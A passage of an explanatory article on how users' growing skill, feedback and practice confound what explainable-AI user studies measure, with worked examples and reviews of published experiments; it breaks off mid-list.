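# How users' growing skill at reading explanations changes what explanation studies measure

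## What explanation studies measure, and why repeated use complicates it

In AI research, an explanation is any account of a model's output that a user sees alongside that output. Modern models are too large for anyone to trace how they produce a single answer, and people who have to act on the answers want some way to predict, check or overrule them. The field that builds these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. In its user studies, researchers show people explanations and measure whether they then do better at a task. Scores often rise with practice, which makes it hard to tell whether the improvement comes from the explanations or from changes in the people using them.

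In a hypothetical factory, a model sorts photographs of circuit boards into sound and defective. An inspector sees each photograph with a heatmap (also called a saliency map) laid over it, which colors the pixels that strongly influenced the classification red and those that had little effect blue. Red on a cracked joint gives the inspector some reason to believe the classification, while red on the serial-number sticker means something is wrong with the model.

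The other case is a bank whose language model recommends approving or declining loans. When it recommends declining one loan, the model writes, "Income is steady, but two missed payments last year suggest a high risk of default." This is a rationale, an explanation that a language model writes in ordinary language. The step-by-step reasoning that many models now display also counts as a rationale.

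Text and graphical explanations are both common in user studies. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers 68 studies of heatmaps alone. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found text in 49 and graphics in 43. Many used both.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the reader

The bank's rationale could be wrong about the model in a way no loan officer would notice. Perhaps the applicant's postcode drove the refusal, and the sentence about missed payments appeared because sentences like it usually follow refusals. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the two terms researchers use to describe this problem. Faithfulness, which some authors call "fidelity" or "correctness", is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility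 is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It will produce convincing justifications, but nothing guarantees that they match the decision. If a judge using a model that predicts reoffending takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that researchers often score plausibility by comparing the words a model highlights with the words people would have highlighted. An unfaithful explanation can score very well on that comparison.

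Language models make the gap wider. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train them favours plausible explanations over ones that accurately describe the model's reasoning. Researchers can't compare an explanation with the model's true reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests. These tests make different assumptions, and their results vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

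Graphical explanations also involve compromises. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) describe how their team built a fake-news detector and hid features with very low scores, giving up some faithfulness to keep the display simple.

What a person learns from an explanation also depends on reader skill, the ability to draw correct conclusions from that kind of explanation. A new inspector may think that red marks the damage, while an experienced one knows that it marks whatever influenced the verdict. If a sticker is red, the experienced inspector can therefore tell that the verdict was based partly on the sticker.

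Readers can also benefit from an explanation without following its reasoning. They can rely on surface cues, which are features of an explanation's form, such as length, hedging or repetition, and ignore the content. Suppose the bank's model tends to produce long, hedged rationales for the applications it gets wrong. A loan officer could improve her decisions by learning to distrust such rationales, without weighing any of the reasons in them.

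### The four outcomes

The most direct test is to have people predict what the model will do. In forward simulation, a participant sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the input changes and the participant predicts how the output will change. For example, they might say whether the bank's model would still refuse the applicant if he had missed only one payment. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 papers with user studies and describes several related tasks, including one in which people try to pick out the cases the model will get wrong. It also cites the researcher Zachary Lipton's warning that simulation is a fair test only when the model is simple enough for a person to hold in mind.

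Other studies measure decision quality by counting how many loans the officer gets right with the model's help. Ideally, this is more than either would get right alone. The officer can do well on this measure without understanding the model.

Studies also measure reliance, which is how often a user follows the model's advice. Reliance is appropriate when the user follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists the usual measures, including the agreement fraction (the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the model's) and the switch fraction (how often a user who first disagreed with the model switches to its answer). Researchers need to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones to tell whether reliance is appropriate, because a user who accepts every answer has perfect agreement even when the model is wrong.

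The fourth outcome is self-rated understanding. Participants mark how far they agree with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm." These ratings are easy to collect, but they are the weakest evidence of the four. Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally raise people's sense of understanding, while results on tested understanding are mixed, and the two measures often differ. The review of 65 studies found that only 4 of the 28 questionnaires in use had been validated in any way.

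Ratings are nonetheless common. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 100 articles, counted 126 measurements of explainability. Of these, 14 were of usefulness, 10 of satisfaction, and two of simulatability, meaning whether a person can reproduce what the system does. Even the survey's sample question for simulatability is a self-rating, because it asks participants whether they *believe* they could give an explanation like the system's.

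### Five ways for a score to rise

Suppose the loan officer correctly predicts the output of the bank's model on 65 of 100 applications in her first week with the rationales, and on 80 of 100 two months later. The rationales appear to have become more useful to her, which raises the question of what has changed.

Perhaps the explanations did. The bank may have installed a new version whose rationales are clearer or more faithful.

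Alternatively, the rationales may have stayed the same while the officer became better at reading their content. Some of her gain may come from having begun to read them at all. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (2026) compares explanations to privacy policies, which people often skip, and links readers' effort to their motivation and prior knowledge.

She may instead have picked up surface cues, like the hedging described above.

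A fourth possibility is that she has learned the model's patterns. After two months she knows that it refuses almost everyone who is self-employed, and she could have learned that without reading the rationales. Many experiments speed up this learning with feedback, telling participants after a trial what the model did or what the right answer was. In *CoAX* (2026), participants predicted the model's output without an explanation, then with one (in the conditions that had one), and then saw the model's actual prediction. *Transferable XAI* (2026) uses similar reviews so that people can learn from their mistakes. When scores rise in such experiments, some of the gain comes from the feedback.

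Finally, she may know more about lending, which helps her both make decisions and predict the model. If the model is right on 85 of 100 applications, someone who always knows the right answer will correctly predict the model's answer on those 85, even with no idea how it works.

Two months of work would probably give her some of each, and the score of 80 does not show how much of each. The proportions matter when something changes. If the bank switches to another model, for example, her knowledge of lending will still apply and her skill at reading rationales may carry over, but her knowledge of the old model's habits and her rule about hedging could mislead her.

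Trust can also change without any gain in understanding. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) stresses that trust and reliance shift as people gain experience with a system. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found in a three-wave survey that participants' use of AI on difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while their confidence in their ability to verify the results fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. The survey covered general AI use, not explanations, and some of the fall in confidence may reflect more realistic judgment. Still, participants relied more on AI while feeling less able to check it. If the loan officer follows the model more often in her third month, that alone doesn't show that she understands it better.

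### Learning effects and study design

The same problem arises within a single session. A learning effect is a change in a participant's score caused by earlier trials rather than by the condition being tested. How much it distorts the results depends on the study's design. In a within-participant design, each person goes through every condition, for instance first without explanations and then with them. In a between-participant design, each person sees only one condition, and researchers compare groups. Rong and colleagues counted slightly more than 55% of papers using between-participant designs, about 30% using within-participant designs, and about 15% mixing the two.

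Within-participant studies need fewer people, which helps when participants are hard to recruit, as radiologists are. But they also let practice in one condition affect results in the next. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a study in which this effect is visible. Its 128 participants rated how well they understood an AI system from seven charts, seeing each chart once alone and once with a written explanation from a language model. Among the half who saw the charts alone first, self-rated understanding was 0.455 points higher with the explanations, on a five-point scale. Among the half who saw the explanations first, the difference was only 0.247 points.

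Practice accounts for the gap. Let *e* be the effect of the explanation and *p* the effect of seeing the charts a second time. Practice improves performance in whichever condition comes second, so the measured difference is *e* + *p* when the explanation comes second and *e* − *p* when it comes first. Solving the two equations gives an *e* of about 0.35 and a *p* of about 0.10. A study that always showed the bare charts first would have overestimated the explanations' effect by nearly a third.

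Mixing the orders cancels *p* only if practice adds the same amount in both. It might not, because reading an explanation could teach people more about a chart than studying the chart without one. Truss and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the first half of each session, before anything could carry over. The gain in understanding held at 0.349. The gain in trust fell from 0.26 points in the full data to 0.095, which was not distinguishable from zero in the smaller comparison. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out the full effect, but the evidence for that effect comes from people who had seen both versions.

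Researchers guard against carry-over in several ways:

- *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested four kinds of explanation on the same people, but shuffled their order and attached each to a different disease and a differently named model. Comprehension scores did not rise as people moved through the survey.
- *Incremental XAI* (2024) gave each participant one type of explanation only, because people tend to stick to the first picture of a system that they learn.

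*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two experiments, with 713 participants in total, in which the order in which people saw a model's outputs had only small effects on the quality of their feedback and on how much they agreed with the model.

A between-participant design stops one condition from contaminating another, but both groups still learn about the task and the model over the trials. If the group with explanations performs better, it may have become better at reading explanations, learned to use surface cues, or picked up facts about the task from the explanations.

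### How rarely studies follow people over time

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that about 0.7% of the past decade's explainable AI papers tested explainability with people. Studies that do involve people seldom bring them back for another session. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that most research on AI-assisted decisions tests an intervention within one session and measures the result immediately, so whether the effect lasts is unknown. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) found that 88 of the 128 most cited articles on trust in AI measured trust only once.

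Mohseni and colleagues recommended repeated measurement in 2020 because users learn a system as they keep using it. Five years later, the organisers of the workshop *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025) were still trying to make such studies practical, and named deployment, evaluation design and data collection as the obstacles. Long studies are expensive and participants drop out. Short studies can pick up the appeal of novelty, as Ma, Zhao and colleagues note in *SPHERE* (2025). They reviewed 39 systems built on language models and found two that developers had put into everyday use and studied to see how people used them, one for three days and the other for more than six months.

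## How an explanation's value depends on its reader

A rising score is hard to interpret without a definition of an explanation's value to its reader. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) takes its definition from decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. It defines an explanation's value as how much the explanation improves someone's decisions on a specified task.

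### Decisions and signals

The main example is a physician choosing between two actions, ordering a biopsy or not ordering one. The unknown fact, which decision theorists call the state, is whether the patient has the disease. A utility function scores each outcome: 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and a fixed value between 0 and 1, written ε, for no biopsy. The task also includes a prior, the probability of disease before she sees any information about the patient. If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy scores *p* on average, so she should order one whenever *p* is greater than ε.

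The signal is whatever she sees before choosing, which can include the patient's data, the model's prediction and an explanation. Guo and colleagues imagine a perfectly rational reader who knows how often each signal occurs with each state. For every case, this reader calculates the probability of disease given the signal and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The reader's average score is the rational benchmark, *R*(signal), and nobody with the same signal can beat it on average. The baseline, *R*(none), is the best average score this reader could get from the prior alone, by taking the same action every time.

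Suppose 30% of patients have the disease and ε is 0.5. Ordering no biopsies scores 0.5 per patient and ordering them for everyone scores 0.3, so the baseline is 0.5. A signal that revealed the disease perfectly would score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so no signal can be worth more than 0.15 on this task.

### The reader who needs no explanation

One would expect the benchmark to rise when the reader also gets an explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Write *X* for the input, *Y* for the model's output and *Z* for an explanation computed from the two. Their Proposition 1 is:

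*R*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Y*)

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without learning anything more about the state, the derived signal can't support better decisions than the original. Anyone who has *X* and *Y* can compute *Z*, so adding *Z* brings no new information, and it does no harm because the ideal reader can ignore it. By the same reasoning, the model's prediction has no value to her if she has everything the model was given.

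The proof assumes that the input and output fully determine the explanation, but language models usually write their rationales with some randomness. The conclusion still holds, because randomness unrelated to the truth adds no information about it. But the conclusion would fail if the reader lacked part of the input. For example, a loan officer who can't open an applicant's payment history could learn from the rationale that the applicant missed two payments.

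Unlike any real reader, the ideal reader also knows exactly how inputs and outputs relate to the truth. Guo and colleagues point out that anyone who gives people explanations assumes they don't extract everything from the information they already have.

### Three measures of value

The theoretic value of explanation is *R*(*X*) − *R*(none), the most that anyone could gain by using the input perfectly. It depends on the task and not on the explanation, so researchers can calculate it before designing an explanation. For a version of the biopsy decision built from hospital records and chest X-rays, with ε at 0.5, Guo and colleagues put it at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They also calculated what each explanation would be worth alone, *R*(*Z*) − *R*(none). Examples of similar patients were worth more than two methods that score the importance of each feature, but all fell well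 short of 0.12, so a physician would still have to get most of the value from the X-ray.

The human-complementary value accounts for what people can already do. Researchers collect the decisions people make without the explanation and give them to the ideal reader as her only signal. Her score, *R*(decisions), measures how much of the available information the decisions contain. The complementary value, *R*(*X*) − *R*(decisions), is what remains for an explanation to bring out. If physicians already use everything in the X-ray, this value is zero.

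User studies measure the behavioral value, which is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it. It is negative when the explanation misleads them. Guo and colleagues note that estimating it usually takes a statistical model that controls for trial order and individual differences, because the estimate would otherwise include learning effects.

They applied all three measures to two earlier studies. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for help. Heatmaps of the words behind the model's verdict raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, examples of similar reviews by 8, and heatmaps that highlighted random words by 7. The 95% intervals for the real and random heatmaps overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10), so much of the benefit may have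 been unrelated to the model's reasons. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely.

In the other study, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted this from a pilot without explanations.

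### How the value changes as readers learn

Real readers fall short of the ideal in different ways. Guo and colleagues describe a misinformed reader, who gets only a noisy version of the information in the input. An explanation helps her if it is easier to use than the input itself. A misoptimizing reader knows the probabilities but doesn't reliably choose the best action, and an explanation may help her judge whether to trust a particular prediction. An uninformed reader doesn't know how inputs or predictions relate to the truth, so she has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. An explanation would help her only if it gave her direct information about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

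The framework describes readers at one moment, but it implies that an unchanged explanation can gain or lose value over time. An uninformed reader who gets feedback can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong predictions, so an explanation that was useless to her becomes useful. Feedback can also improve her unaided decisions, which shrinks the explanation's complementary value.

With the rationales, the loan officer's score at predicting the bank's model rose from 65 to 80. Suppose the bank had also tested her without the rationales each time. If she had scored 60 and then 62 without them, their value would have grown from 5 points to 18. If she had scored 60 and then 78, their value would have fallen from 5 points to 2. The 15-point rise in her score with the rationales is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether their value grew or fell.

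### What the reader's intuitions add

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) starts with readers who know little instead of everything. The paper distinguishes between understanding the task (what the right answer is), the model (what it will answer) and the model's errors (whether its answer is wrong). It uses "intuitions" to mean whatever a person already believes about the task, such as that older offenders are less likely to reoffend.

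They prove two theorems about explanations derived from the model alone. When people can't see the model's answer, these explanations can help them predict it, even if they have no intuitions about the task. When people can see the answer, the explanations can't improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors unless they have intuitions of their own.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model files articles containing that string under sports. But the alien can't tell whether those articles are about sports, so it can't catch the model's mistakes. Together with Proposition 1, this suggests that explanations improve decisions mainly for people who know enough to judge an explanation but not enough to do without it.

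Readers' intuitions about an explanation may reveal that the model used something irrelevant, or used something relevant in the wrong direction. For example, a model that predicts reoffending *because* a defendant is well educated probably has the relationship backwards.

An explanation can also add to a reader's intuitions. One model counterintuitively treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review was fake. The fake reviews in its data came from paid writers describing Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighborhood. A reader who works this out can use it to judge later reviews without an explanation.

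Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuitions by asking 242 people to use someone's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. Everyone saw a synthetic model's prediction and which of the two features had mattered more to it. For some participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants had little to check the model against, and they agreed with it 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for people who saw the real names.

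Seventy of the participants who saw the real names believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with the model 90.71% of the time when the explanation pointed to education, but only 83.57% when it pointed to age. The model made the same predictions in both cases, so the seven-point difference comes from the explanations. Agreement fell to 25% or less when the predictions themselves contradicted these beliefs, but participants could have rejected those predictions without reading the explanation. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, and Chen and colleagues say it supports their account but does not directly validate the theorems.

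In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while working with an AI system, to see how they used their intuitions. Participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the right answer, when the explanation relied on features they found unconvincing, or when the case looked like one the AI would handle badly.

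Explanations that scored each feature's contribution made participants more likely to follow wrong predictions. Showing two similar past cases with the AI's predictions and the true answers worked better, and people and AI together outperformed either alone. This is compatible with the theorems, because true answers don't come from the model and can reveal something about its errors. However, the sample was small and unusually expert, and 42% of participants considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI tools.

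### A cue that works without insight

The loan officer doesn't need intuitions about lending to benefit from hedging. Suppose that the bank's model is right on 70% of cases, and that its rationales hedge in 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. For each answer she decides whether to accept or reject it. Accepting everything makes her judgment correct 70% of the time. If she rejects every hedged answer and accepts the rest, she does better:

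0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.63 + 0.18 = 81%

The rule works because 72% of hedged answers are wrong (0.18 out of 0.25), compared with 16% of the others. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the baseline is 0.70 and the hedging alone adds 0.11.

The officer learned the connection between hedging and error from feedback, so she got better at detecting errors with no intuitions about lending. This is consistent with the second theorem because Chen and colleagues assume that the model's answer is already the best it can give, so that the explanation holds nothing that would improve it. That assumption fails here. If the only possible answers are "approve" and "decline", the bank could raise the model's accuracy to 81% by reversing every hedged answer.

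Her improvement is real and would show up in any test that uses the same model. Perhaps unfamiliar applications make the model more likely both to hedge and to be wrong, but she can use hedging to predict errors without knowing why the two are associated. The association gives her no insight into how the model reaches its answers. Her rule about hedging wouldn't help her predict, for example, whether the model would still refuse an applicant with one fewer missed payment.

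Now suppose an update makes hedging equally common, at 20%, in right and wrong answers. The model is still right on 70% of cases, but the officer keeps her habit:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 62%

She would now do better to accept everything. These numbers are invented, but researchers have tested how people respond to hedging and length in real rationales.

An older experiment, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), shows a similar loss with real participants. They played a game in which an AI adviser helped them decide whether objects were defective. The researchers set the right answers at random, so players couldn't learn the task itself, only where the adviser went wrong, for example on blue squares. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so a player who always accepted an adviser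 with 80% accuracy would break even.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. Players did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it did, they did worse than with no update because they had to relearn when to trust the adviser. The game had no explanations, so knowing how a model tends to behave is enough to produce both the improvement and the later loss.

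Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates by retraining models on more examples, using data about reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. The new models performed better overall but kept only 40% to 76% of the old models' correct answers, depending on the data and the type of model.

### The difference of gains

Experiments that record scores over time can separate some of these effects by comparing gains. Let *G* be a group's final score minus its starting score. One group sees real explanations, another sees none, and a third sees placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model or the task. The comparison is:

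(*G* real − *G* none) against (*G* placebo − *G* none)

*G*<sub>none</sub> measures what people learn without explanations. It includes practice with the interface, knowledge of the task and familiarity with the model's patterns, without separating them.

Subtracting it from *G* real leaves the extra improvement that came with the explanations, whatever the mechanism. The subtraction assumes that both groups would otherwise have learned equally fast, but people reading explanations may pay less attention to the model's patterns.

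The placebo condition measures the effect of having something to read, which might make people slow down or just feel more confident. Mohseni and colleagues found that most studies compare explanations with no explanation at all. They describe a proposal to use placebos as the baseline instead, because people tend to respond well to anything that looks like an explanation.

Any gain that remains after the placebo comparison comes from something specific to the real explanations, which could be their reasons or their surface cues. In the hedging example, suppose the group without rationales and the placebo group both stay at 70% while the group with real rationales rises to 81%. The formula gives a gain of 11 points for real rationales and 0 for placebos, and all 11 points come from hedging, a surface cue.

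In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared all three groups by asking 189 people to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments in made-up cases. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. One group also read an informative explanation, for instance that people with long lifespans should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another read a placebo that only restated that the best age would pay the most. Everyone then did ten test cases without explanations. The table shows the average error per choice, in years.

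| Group | Practice | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 | 0.36 |
| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 | 0.43 |

The formula gives 0.07 years for informative explanations and −0.05 for placebos. People given informative explanations gained 0.43 years, but people without explanations gained 0.36, so a study with only the informative group would have greatly overestimated the explanations' effect.

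However, these figures probably understate the explanations' effect, because the practice score is an average over ten cases and the informative group could learn from explanations after the first case. A cleaner design would test everyone before they read any explanation.

On the test, the informative group made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group. It also made smaller errors than the group with no explanations, but that difference was not significant, though it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. The explanations were mostly about pension rules, so participants were learning more about the task than about a model.

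The choice of placebo also matters. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used real explanations attached to the wrong cases as its placebo. The readers were language models estimating how far off a forecast of household electricity use would be. Their accuracy was 45.0% with no written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Their average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right explanation and to 3.90 with the wrong one, though the second increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Without the placebo, researchers might have attributed the extra confidence to what the explanations said.

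A mismatched explanation keeps the style of a real one, but it can mislead readers. If it lowers their scores, the real explanation looks better by comparison. Shymanski and colleagues consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline for this kind of study, and used empty restatements instead. But these restatements can differ from real explanations in length and style as well as content.

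### Tests that separate the accounts

The loan officer's gains alone can't show whether she reads the reasons, uses a surface cue, knows the model's patterns or knows about lending. Researchers can find out more by changing one thing at a time after she has learned. The table shows how each change should affect her score if she relies on only one of these four.

| Test | Reads the content | Uses a surface cue | Knows the model's patterns | Knows the task |
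|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the cue, keep the content | Holds | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Change the content, keep the cue | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Swap the model | Mostly holds | Holds only if the cue still works | Falls | Holds |
| Withdraw the explanation | Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds |

Researchers could change the cue by rewriting the rationales so that hedging is equally common in those for right and wrong answers, while keeping the reasons the same. An officer who relies only on hedging would drop from 81% to 62%, as she did after the update. Hedging is hard to isolate because "may suggest a high risk" and "shows a high risk" differ in meaning as well as style. Length is easier to change without altering the reasons.

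Researchers could also run the opposite test, replacing the reasons with ones from other applications and leaving the hedging in place. If she still scores 81%, she wasn't using the reasons.

Swapping the model works best if the new one is equally accurate but makes different mistakes. If its accuracy also changes, that alone could change the reader's score.

A withdrawal test takes the explanations away from a reader and measures her score without them. If her score drops, she still depends on the explanations, but the test doesn't show whether she depends on their reasons or their cues. If her score holds, the explanations may still have been useful earlier. For example, someone who learned from the "Chicago" explanation why fake reviews lack detail no longer needs to see it.

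Real users probably rely on several of these at once, so researchers should expect partial drops and will need more than one test to interpret them. Researchers should also withhold feedback during testing, because the officer could otherwise notice that hedging no longer predicts errors and abandon her rule partway through. She would then look less dependent on the rule than she was.

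## Experiments in which people learn to predict a model

People new to a model have to learn how it behaves before they can predict its outputs, so every prediction experiment partly measures learning. Researchers have tried several designs to separate this learning from the effect of the explanations. Each design fixed a fault in an earlier one, and some introduced new ones.

### Feedback without explanations

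Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, asked online workers to predict the behavior of a visual question-answering model, which takes a photograph and a question about it and picks one of 1,000 fixed answers. When asked the color of the grass, the model tended to name a dominant color in the photograph, even if the photograph showed no grass. It often based its answer on only the first few words of the question.

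The 280 workers each had one question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 photographs. Some did failure prediction, judging whether the model would answer correctly. The others did answer prediction, picking the model's exact answer. For answer prediction, the researchers matched questions with random photographs, so a worker might have to predict what color the model would give for an umbrella in a picture without one. Workers had to know the model to predict its answers for such pairs, because knowing what was in the photograph did not help much.

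Some workers got feedback after each of the first 50 photographs, but none got it during the last 50, which were the test. In failure prediction, workers without feedback scored 62.66%, slightly better than the 58.29% from always predicting success. Feedback raised the score by 13.09 points. In answer prediction, it raised the score from 21.27% to 51.11%. Both groups went through all 100 photographs, so practice with the interface can't explain the difference.

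Workers could have made about a third of the gain in answer prediction just by learning the model's most common answer to each question ("no" for rain, for example). A worker who always gave that answer would have scored 31.43%. For the rest of the gain, workers had to connect the model's answers to what the photographs looked like. They noticed, for instance, that the model was bad at counting people and relied on the general layout of the scene.

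Other workers also got explanations. Some saw a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. Others saw attention maps, which show the parts of the photograph and the question that the model weighted most, or a heatmap from Grad-CAM, which marks the large patches of an image that contributed to the output. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, whether workers had them throughout, only during training, or only in a test with no feedback beforehand.

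Perhaps the explanations held little information about when the model would fail. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict the same failures. A network given only the bar chart's top-five confidences reached 61.43% accuracy, about three points better than always predicting success, so even a very good reader could not have learned much from the chart alone. Another network, given Grad-CAM maps and the wording of the question, reached 73.14%, slightly below workers who had only feedback. The comparison is loose, because the networks had far more training examples and the workers could see the photographs.

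Workers may also have read too much into the explanations. In a footnote, Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that when they piloted the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "overfit" to the explanations and "hallucinate patterns". The first version of the paper, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), concluded that workers seemed to overfit too, and did slightly worse at answer prediction with explanations than without. The 2018 version reports only that there was no significant difference. In the first version, only 14 people did each task with each kind of explanation, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

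The first version also reports a case in which help raised scores during training and lowered them afterwards. Fourteen workers trained on montages of 4 to 16 photographs to which the model had given the same answer. They guessed that answer 68.7% of the time, against 49.3% for workers who trained on single photographs. On the test, which used single photographs for everyone, they scored 41.6% against 51.1%. The montages made it easy to see what a group of pictures had in common, but that seems to have made it harder to learn what the model did with one picture.

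In informal tests, the researchers found that people's ability to predict one question-answering model carried over to another. So some of what workers learned may have been about that type of model rather than the specific one they saw.

### The same people before and after

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, listed this study among several that had shown explanations alongside the items people were predicting. That is risky, because many explanations give the answer away. LIME, for example, approximates the model around a single input with a weighted sum of features, and it displays the probability that results. A participant can copy the answer from it and learn nothing about the model. (Leaks of this kind raise scores, so they can't be why Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no benefit.)

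Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples and the test items apart. Their forward simulation test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the right answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the inputs from phase 2 again, still without explanations for those inputs.

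The change in accuracy between phases 2 and 4 was the estimate of the explanations' effect. A counterfactual simulation test worked similarly. Participants saw an input, its correct answer and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. In a second round, they repeated the same items with an explanation of the original output.

The researchers also chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Someone who knows every right answer but nothing about the model scores only 50% on such a set. This easy precaution keeps knowledge of the task from being mistaken for knowledge of the model.

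Thirty-two students with some background in computer science or statistics took 39 tests on film reviews or records of people's incomes. Only two of the five kinds of explanation produced a significant result. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income records by 11.25 points (margin of error 8.83). Prototype explanations, which show a similar case the model has learned from, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (margin of error 8.55). Most combinations of explanation and data were tested on only a handful of students. The paper reports 20 comparisons, some of them overlapping, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance.

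One of the film reviews described a film as "bittersweet", and the model classed the review as positive. Anchor, a method that explains an output with a rule, gave "bittersweet" as the rule's only condition. Participants then had to predict the output for a version with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and a few other changes. The rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so participants could not use it for this prediction.

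Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions.

### What the fixed order adds

Everyone in this study saw the unexplained examples first and the explained ones second. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that this order creates learning effects that could heavily bias the results. By phase 4, participants had studied the 16 examples twice and had already thought about every test item once. The design therefore can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, which is correct only if practice had no effect. They could have measured the effect of practice with a group that studied the examples a second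 time without explanations.

They did check for a different problem, regression to the mean, in which people who were unlucky in the first round do better in the second whatever happens in between. The largest improvements came from groups whose first scores were above or very close to average, so bad luck at the start probably didn't produce them, but this check can't show whether practice did.

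The published figures give a rough idea of how much practice might matter. In the forward test, accuracy changed by an average of 0.2 points across the five kinds of explanation, and for three of them it fell. If practice raised accuracy much there, the explanations must have lowered it by about as much. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five, by 6.1 points on average, and a practice effect common to every group would produce the same pattern. With prototype explanations, accuracy rose by 9.53 points, about 3.5 more than this average, and that difference is well inside the margin of error. All five kinds of explanation may have helped, but this design can't separate their effect from that of seeing the same questions a second time.

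### Separate groups and an uninformative heatmap

Colin and colleagues assigned each person to only one condition. Six groups each trained with heatmaps from a different method. A baseline group trained on the same images without heatmaps. A control group got heatmaps of whatever stands out to the eye in each image, which a program computed without using the model. This placebo tested whether having any heatmap makes people more attentive.

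The paper's three "sessions" were short rounds in one sitting of about five to eight minutes. In each round, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, and some groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps. They could look back at the five examples from that round, which reduced the strain on memory that Hase and Bansal's students had complained of. In total, each participant studied 15 images and predicted the model's output for 21 others.

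The heatmaps were removed before the test, so people couldn't score well by spotting a surface cue in them. They had to learn something from the training images that they could still use without a heatmap.

There were three tasks, each a choice between two classes:

- **Husky vs. Wolf.** The model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, more than on the animal. Half of its outputs were wrong, so knowing dogs from wolves was no help.
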